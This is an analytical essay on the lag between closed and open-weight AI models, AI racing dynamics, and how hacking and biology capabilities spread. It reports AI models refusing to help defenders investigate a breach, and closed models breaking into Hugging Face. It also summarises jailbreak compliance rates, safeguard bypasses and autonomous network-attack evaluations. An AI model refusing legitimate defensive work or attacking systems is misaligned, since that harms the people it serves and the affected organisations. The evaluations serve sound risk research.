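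Released weights are the biggest exception, because in the model people can only use AI systems they train themselves. Someone who downloads R1 gets its performance and pays only to run it. How long they wait for such a system depends on how soon a capable developer releases the weights.

### How long a lead should last

Suppose a leader spends 20 times as much as a follower, both budgets stay constant, and efficiency rises 4× a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level when efficiency has made up for the difference in spending:

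gᵗ = R, so t = ln R / ln g

If the leader spends 20 times as much as the follower (R = 20) and efficiency rises 4-fold a year (g = 4), the follower catches up after t = ln 20 / ln 4 = 3.00 / 1.39, or about 2.2 years. For the follower to catch up in six months, efficiency would have to rise 20-fold in half a year, or 400-fold in a year. Nobody has measured a typical rate close to that.

The table gives the same calculation in months for other spending ratios and for the two catch-up rates from MIRI's study, 16× and 60×.

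| Leader's spending compared with the follower's | 4× a year | 16× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 26 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 5 months | 3 months |

A lag of three or four months appears only in the bottom right corner, where spending is fairly equal and catch-up is extremely fast. If real lags are that short, something besides the general fall in costs is helping followers.

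### How long leads have lasted

The open-weight lag is the number of months between a capability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. The research group Epoch AI estimated it in October 2025 using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each score that both kinds of model had reached, Epoch measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The lag varied a good deal and was occasionally zero. For a while in 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the score of the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

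Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a somewhat different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch recalculated the scores repeatedly from resampled test results, and treated an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch said even this may be too short, because leading companies do not always release their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them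 more to public ones. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap is widening, since it is small and the method changed in between. Epoch had not updated the general figure by the end of October 2026, though Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate estimate of six to seven months for cyber tasks.

Most other estimates are longer than four months. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI has also compared models by country rather than by whether they were open or closed, and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, and by seven on average.

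Commentators disagreed most about Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing a front-end coding ranking in which K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, agreed that K3 was closing the gap but found it brittle in ways that suggested tuning to the tests. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind, and probably six. K3 could lead in one kind of coding and still be that far behind overall, so his estimate seems safer.

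*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, concludes that the time open models take to match closed ones has halved with each era of language models. The paper identifies three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each, using four tests chosen for that era. An updated R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model after 8.5 months. In the current era, which the paper dates from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

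But three eras give only two halvings, and the result depends on which model is chosen to start an era. The latest lag is six months if measured from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5. A model that matches the first model of an era may also still trail the current leader. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7 when K2.6 came out. Cloutier and colleagues say that K3 beats Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. A lag of six to eight months on broad measures of ability seems more likely than three or four, and there is no clear trend.

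### Why followers are so close

Even eight months is much shorter than the 26 months in the worked example, partly because the spending ratio is usually smaller than 20. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho, who also led the Rosetta Stone study, treats a tenfold gap in compute as typical. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵.

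R1 arrived 130 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1. o1's lead is more likely to have come mainly from a new method than from a larger budget, and a follower who can work out the method does not need to spend as much as the leader. If efficiency alone had closed a tenfold gap in that time, it would have been improving more than 600-fold a year. Simply knowing that something can be done also helps. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small group of academics came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

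Ho considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Each closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. He doubts that poorer developers invent faster, since testing ideas takes a lot of compute and the richest companies can hire the best researchers. Leaders can also copy followers' methods. And after learning how a new model is made, a follower has to spend perhaps three months training its own, while the leader keeps working.

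The benefits of distillation are more one-sided and go mostly to followers, because the leader has little to learn from a weaker model. Ho thinks distillation can cut the compute needed by a factor of several across a broad range of tasks and by much more on narrow ones, though his evidence is patchy and he calls this a weak guess. He doubts that it saves the full factor of ten. The savings also shrink as the student model gets smaller. On the AIME mathematics test, R1's distilled version with 32 billion parameters came within about seven points of R1, but the version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

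These pieces nearly account for the observed lag. With a tenfold spending gap and efficiency rising 4× a year, the expected lag is 20 months. If distillation reduces the effective gap from 10 to 3, it falls to 10 months. Followers' budgets grow as well. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ thirteen months earlier, which is growth of about 1.7× a year. If h is the yearly growth in the follower's compute, the formula becomes

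t = ln R / (ln g + ln h)

and with R = 3, g = 4 and h = 1.7 the lag is about seven months. (At MIRI's 16× a year, which already includes distillation, the full tenfold gap gives 10 months before any growth in budgets.) These inputs are loose enough that the close match is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that short lags don't require a hidden breakthrough in efficiency.

Ho thinks American companies may pull ahead and keep their leads for longer, because they are building enormous data centres while export controls limit Chinese companies' supply of chips. He thinks American companies may also benefit more from using their own best models to do AI research. He is unsure about the longer run because China may make more of its own chips.

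### What a short lead does to safety

Suppose the leading developer finds signs that its newest model is dangerous and wants to spend some months making it safer. The closer its rivals are, the more it risks losing its lead by pausing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a simple game.

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory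 as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on Δ, the difference in capability between the best team and the runner-up. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e). It will therefore overtake whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

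The leader's safety level can be at most Δ/e. At that level, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is at least as large as e. With complete enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into units of Δ. The important result is that a smaller lead reduces safety.

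Adding teams tends to shrink the lead. If every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). With μ and e both equal to 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can be especially dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that information about other teams' capabilities increases the danger. An open-weight release gives rivals this information, since they can download the model and test how close its developer is.

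But the formula depends only on the best two teams, so a cheap copy that ranks third or lower leaves Δ unchanged. This considerably weakens the argument that R1 pushed the leaders into cutting corners. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a model every 51 days on average in the current era. Each probably worries more about the other than about an open-weight developer six months behind.

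The game also simplifies the real industry. It consists of a single race, whereas companies release one model after another and can fall behind on one without losing everything. In the game, safety work always slows a team down, but in practice some of it makes products more reliable and easier to sell. The game also assumes that finishing first is decisive, which is realistic only if the first sufficiently advanced AI gives its owner lasting power over everyone else.

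### Anthropic's pause commitment and the calls to slow down

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

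A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause may make the world less safe if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place at the front. But the policy resembles the leader's strategy in the racing game, where safety depends on the size of the lead. Followers gain some influence over a leader's safety choices, because by catching up they can remove the condition under which it would pause. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant lead. A two-month lead over OpenAI might not count, and then the distance to DeepSeek or Moonshot would make no difference.

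That distance matters if the leading companies agree to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's own delay of a model as an example of caution.

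Meta's delay is slight evidence against the bleakest reading of the racing game, because the company held back a product even though it was not in the lead. Accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so the agreement among the leaders is weak evidence of what they would do if a pause threatened their position.

If the American leaders acted as one team, the runner-up would be the best developer outside the agreement. Their lead would then be the six to eight months that separate them from the best open-weight and Chinese models, rather than the weeks or months that separate them from each other. Coordination would give them more time, but cheap replication would limit how much. Pilz and colleagues made the same point about pauses in general, arguing that a pause probably works only while few actors have the dangerous capability and that the access effect keeps increasing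 their number.

The published lags don't directly show how long such a pause could last. The blogger scaling01 distinguishes two gaps in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap, which Epoch estimates, is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. A leader considering a pause needs the forward-looking gap, which is a forecast and could be longer or shorter than the backward-looking one.

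### Does quick copying weaken the race?

On the other hand, if rivals can copy any advance within months, being first is worth less, and companies might take fewer risks to get there. In the racing game this would mean lower enmity, because a team that can soon copy the winner minds losing less. The leader's safety is Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, so copying that halves both leaves safety unchanged. Copying makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

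Fast copying might slow the race for commercial prizes by making them smaller. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that good, cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leading companies' profit margins. So far, though, the leaders have behaved as if the prize were growing. The average time between major releases fell from 213 days in the first of the three eras to 120 in the second and 51 in the third, while copying got faster by SemiAnalysis's measure. Other things changed too, so this doesn't prove that copying speeds up the race, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying slows it. Companies may be releasing models more often because a short lead has to be renewed more often.

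The argument is even weaker for political or military prizes. A government that fears what a rival would do with the first very powerful AI, and expects a six-month lead to be decisive, will not be reassured by the prospect of having its own copy six months later.

Followers who learn from the leader's outputs should also slow down if the leader stops. In the rough calculation above, removing the benefit of distillation restores the full tenfold gap and lengthens the lag from about seven months to about fourteen. A group of leaders that kept its best models private might therefore have twice as long as the public comparisons suggest.

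However, if the leader pauses training but keeps selling its current model, followers can go on learning from that model until they are close to its level. Their dependence on it protects the leader only if the leader withholds the model or the followers stall once they have caught up. They may not stall, since they can continue with reinforcement learning, which Ho thinks they need anyway to reason well across many kinds of task.

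Leaders can withhold a model for a while, as they already do before every release. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it, and that Anthropic held Fable 5 back for about 114 days. Followers cannot distil a model during that time unless somebody steals it or leaks its outputs. But withholding costs the leader the income that pays for its lead. A leader that stops alone will also eventually slow the distillers, but not close competitors such as OpenAI or Google that train their own frontier models from scratch.

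## How dangerous capabilities spread

Criminals or terrorists who want an AI model's help can use one that someone else has trained, so the gap between the leading developers and their rivals matters less to them than whether anyone with a good enough model will let them use it.

### Training, access and running costs

Someone who wants to misuse a model has to train one or get access to an existing one, through a company's service or by downloading the weights. Training is expensive, access depends on what the owner allows, and running a model takes chips that somebody has to pay for.

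More efficient methods make training cheaper and often make running a model cheaper too. DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, for example, reduces the computation needed for both. Reasoning models offset part of that saving because they generate so much text before they answer. Greater efficiency doesn't by itself give others access to a model. DeepSeek could have trained R1 at the same cost and kept it on its own servers.

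Downloading a model is also far quicker than waiting for training to become affordable. If costs keep falling 4× a year, repeating V3's $5.6 million training run will cost about $22,000 after four years. At the 16× a year that MIRI's study found for followers, the same drop would take two years. A skilled individual might then be able to repeat the run, whereas anyone could download V3 for free as soon as DeepSeek published it.

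Running costs can still keep the largest models away from hobbyists. Just holding Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights in memory takes about twenty 80-gigabyte H100 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $40 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Renting chips leaves a record of who paid, but Forkast pointed out that people who host K3 themselves avoid the safeguards on Moonshot's own service.

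### One release serves everyone

A tenfold fall in training costs might raise the number of organisations that can build a given model from ten to a hundred. If one of them publishes the weights, anyone who can afford to run the model can use it. The decision to release the weights therefore seems to matter more for misuse than the cost of training.

The two are connected, though, because cheaper training increases the number of developers who could make that decision. If n developers have a dangerous model and each publishes it with probability p, independently of the others, then

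P(at least one release) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of publishing a model with dangerous capabilities, the chance that at least one does is 19% for two developers and 65% for ten. Real developers influence one another, and a single government could forbid several of them from publishing, so the true figure may be lower. Still, as training gets cheaper, more developers can build such models, and a policy that relies on all of them holding back becomes less reliable.

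Clark thinks open-weight models near the frontier undermine most existing ideas about AI policy, which assume that a few companies run the best models and can check who their customers are.

Amodei was less worried about openness when he spoke to ChinaTalk soon after R1's release. He called the availability of the weights mostly "a red herring" and said he would have written nearly the same essay if DeepSeek had only sold access to its models. His concern was how powerful a model was. He did not want China to get a very powerful one through theft or publication, and he thought a weak one was harmless either way.

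That view is sensible for competition between companies or states, since the Chinese government gains little from the publication of a model that a Chinese company already has. But an individual with no laboratory gains a great deal. Amodei's own proposals also depend on closed weights. He suggested letting Chinese customers use American models to develop drugs while blocking questions about hydrogen bombs, which is possible only if the developer runs the model. He was right that an open model too weak to help with an attack is harmless however many people download it, so it is important to measure how strong open models are.

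The measurement has to allow for what users can do after the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it with further training. A developer can judge a closed model by what it does with its safeguards in place. Suppose c is a model's capability as released, u is what further training can add, s is what safeguards hold back, and T is the level at which misuse becomes a serious danger. Then

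open-weight model: dangerous if c + u > T

closed model: dangerous if c − s > T

An open model therefore becomes dangerous at a lower level of capability, and the difference is u + s. Both can change. Britain's AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. But according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, bypassing them took experts 40 times as much effort with one model as with another released six months earlier, so s can grow quickly when a developer works on safeguards.

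DeepSeek's early models had weak safeguards to begin with. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find in textbooks or on Google. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's model did the worst of basically any the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think models were "literally dangerous" in this way yet, but thought they might be within a year or two.

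### How good open models are at hacking

Tests of cyberattack skills provide the best evidence on how far dangerous capabilities have spread, because testers can give a model a practice target and see whether it breaks in. In late 2025, CAISI compared seven models on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications, and Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions.

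| Model | Released | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Open | 26.7% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Open | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| Anthropic Opus 4 | May 2025 | Closed | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | August 2025 | Open | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | Open | 36.7% | 40.0% |
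| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Open | 50.5% | 40.0% |

R1, the model that caused the shock, had the lowest Cybench score of the seven models. The highest-scoring open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored three times as high and is American, so restricting only Chinese developers would not have stopped these capabilities from spreading. CAISI also found that people had downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking only a tenth as often as R1 in the month after its release. Low demand offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker needs only one copy.

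By the spring of 2026 the leading open-weight models included DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's estimate that it trailed the frontier by eight months overall rests on a statistical method from school testing, which estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ together. The chance that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. This gap means GPT-5.5 had about 13 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solved half the time. On a set of difficult hacking problems, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro scored 32%, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the problems.

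DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests were private. But CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American models to look good. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to its 2025 evaluation by saying "American AI dominates", so a second opinion from abroad is useful.

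### UK AISI's estimate of the gap

In July 2026 UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

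The estimate rests on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A data analyst might manage the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually take a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

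The other test measures whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. UK AISI's experts built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a path of 32 steps from the first foothold to the final goal. They think a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5, which puts it nearly seven months behind. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not at the frontier of hacking even when new.

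Open models were further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. Clark took this as a sign that they lack some general ability that the best closed models have. The gap also fits Taboga's doubts about imitation over long tasks. But UK AISI has only a few simulated networks and considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks. The institute also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

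The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. Much of V4 Pro's advantage probably comes from DeepSeek's discount for text the model has already processed, since an agent rereads its history at every step. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 100 million input tokens cost $174 at the full rate and $1.45 at the discounted rate.

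CAISI found that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, depending on the comparison. Even at the same price, an attacker might prefer the open model because nobody can cut off their access. Safeguards barely hindered UK AISI's tests of the open models, and V4 Pro's occasional refusals were easy to bypass.

UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. The larger uncertainty is whether the lag will stay the same. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. If the lag held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but UK AISI's results do not guarantee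 that a harder advance can be copied as quickly as an easier one.

### The test of Kimi K3

K3 was an early chance to see how open models would change after those jumps. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They switched off the safeguards on the best American models for the comparison and found K3 well behind those models.

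One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Arbitrary code execution | Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | Complete attacks |
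|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 | Not reported |

K3's one complete attack matters more than its low average suggests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has told it to and given it a way in. An attacker who fails can try again, so low running costs can make up for unreliability. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is 10%, that chance is 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22.

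This calculation is too pessimistic for real networks because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately built a path through it. In a real company, the first few failures might alert someone. Ten attempts are also too few to measure q well, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out the simulated attack. The testers ran only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. K3 might be closer to the frontier at other kinds of hacking.

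### Whether closed safeguards slow the spread

Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on general ability but scored less than half as high as the leading models on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains the gap. American officials accuse Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have learned a lot about programming from those outputs but very little about attacks. If this explanation is correct, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of the most dangerous skills to open ones.

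The explanation is plausible but unproven. Open models tend to fall behind on long, difficult tasks in any subject, and developing an exploit is such a task. The protection would also be temporary, because a developer can teach hacking by reinforcement learning instead. A program can check whether an attack on a practice target worked, much as a program checked R1's answers in mathematics.

Z.ai appears to have done something similar with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company let the model practise finding flaws in controlled environments. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed those two but beat the other models Z.ai tested. These are the company's own figures, and the experience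 with V4 Pro is a reason to discount them.

By November, outside testers were also finding smaller gaps between open and closed models. The Israeli security company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several newly built web applications and gave each model three runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, each found 86% per run, and only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once. Each flaw cost $0.81 to find with DeepSeek's model, $10.49 with GLM-5.3, and $9.54 to $31.85 with the closed models, though these prices leave out parts of a full scan.

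When most models find nearly all the flaws in a test, the test cannot show which models would do better on harder flaws. A Security also did not test any Anthropic models. Its results are best read as evidence that cheap open models now find ordinary web flaws about as well as expensive closed ones.

A test by the American company Vals is closer to UK AISI's simulated network. It used two simulated companies, one that could be reached through its public website and one that a model had to break into through another company's network. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, gives an average of 73% for DeepSeek and 81% for Daybreak, OpenAI's most advanced hacking model, which only trusted partners can use. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

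Because the tests differ, they don't show that open models closed most of K3's gap in four months. Open models may have closed it on routine attacks while remaining well behind on the hardest exploits. The best general estimate is still a lag of four to seven months, with a shorter lag on routine work and probably a longer one on the hardest tasks.

### Misuse so far

Criminals have noticed these models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a consultant at the security company GuidePoint who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. In August, researchers at another company, Dream, found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that lets a model act, and an open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the attack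 may not have used an open-weight model.

No evaluation or incident described here shows an open-weight model causing catastrophic harm. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* argues that Chinese open models do not yet seem capable of much damage, which was a reasonable judgement of K3 in July 2026. But the lack of catastrophic harm so far is weak evidence about the next few years. Open models became able to complete simulated attacks only in 2026, so there have been few opportunities for serious misuse and few chances to observe it.

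The most alarming hacking incident of that summer came in July, when two closed OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese open model then helped with the defence. According to Axios, Hugging Face turned to the model, GLM-5.2, because safeguards meant to stop attackers made American models refuse to help investigate the breach. Closed weights let a developer control what customers can do with a model, but they did not ensure that OpenAI could control its own models.

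### Biology

An engineered epidemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, but there is less evidence about AI's contribution, and it is more mixed. Models help a lot with written plans. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without a scientific background were asked to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions compared with those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is smaller than the odds suggest. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the other group did, which is 2.7 times the rate.

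*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory instructions. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without a teacher on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The judges did not know who had used AI.

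The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

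So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

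A 1.4-fold gain matters less when few people succeed. The pooled estimate for the whole central sequence was a 1.3-fold gain, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 9%. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices could not tell. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. A trained biologist would catch more of the mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI would help someone who already has the skills.

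The participants used closed models with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, so in that respect the trial resembled using an open-weight model. A lag of four to eight months implies that open models reached the same level between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. The trial therefore suggests that the first open models at that level gave novices modest practical help. It cannot rule out much greater help from K3 or its successors, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Real attackers would also have to find the materials and set up a laboratory, which the researchers did for the participants.

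OpenAI studied the worst case for gpt-oss before releasing it. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the study found that the best models on one task, both open and closed, came within five percentage points of the estimated performance of human experts. The researchers concluded that the release could add to biological risk, but OpenAI still went ahead. A small increase in risk may be acceptable when other open models are nearly as capable, but if every developer reasons this way, the small increases can add up to a large one.

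### The time defenders have to prepare

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a chance to act. If a closed model can find a serious flaw in widely used software, defenders can use it to find and repair the flaw before an open model lets everyone else find it. UK AISI calls this preparation time and says that four to seven months leaves only a short window.

How much the window helps depends on how quickly people install repairs. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get a repair every h months, the share still vulnerable after a lag of L months is

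share vulnerable = 2^(−L/h)

If half of the remaining vulnerable machines are patched every two months, a figure chosen only for illustration, 25% of machines are still vulnerable after four months, 9% after seven and 3% after ten. Shortening the lag between the closed model's appearance and attackers getting their own copy from ten months to four therefore leaves eight times as many targets. The calculation also assumes that defenders find the flaw as soon as the closed model appears. If they take two months to find it and the lag is four months, half of the machines are still vulnerable when attackers get their copy.

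Software suits this kind of defence because finding a flaw is most of the work of repairing it, and a company can send the same repair to millions of machines at almost no cost. Attackers and defenders can use the same model. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and Axios reports that some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai also delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. That is enough time to repair a few urgent flaws, but hardly enough for hospitals and factories that update their machines once a year.

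Cheap open models help defenders with small budgets too. The head of Vals, quoted by The Geek, thinks their price gives security teams a strong reason to use them. The models probably help defenders more for some targets and attackers more for others. A large technology company can run them on its own code every night, while a small town with an old computer system may never fix the flaws they find.

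Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. An AI model can show how to make a pathogen more dangerous without producing a vaccine, and defenders can't send everyone a fix as they can with software. A new vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and distributed, and each step can take months even in an emergency. Defenders also have to prepare for many pathogens, while an attacker needs only one that works. An epidemic keeps spreading after the initial attack and causes deaths that can't be reversed, whereas a company hit by a cyberattack can restore its data from a backup.

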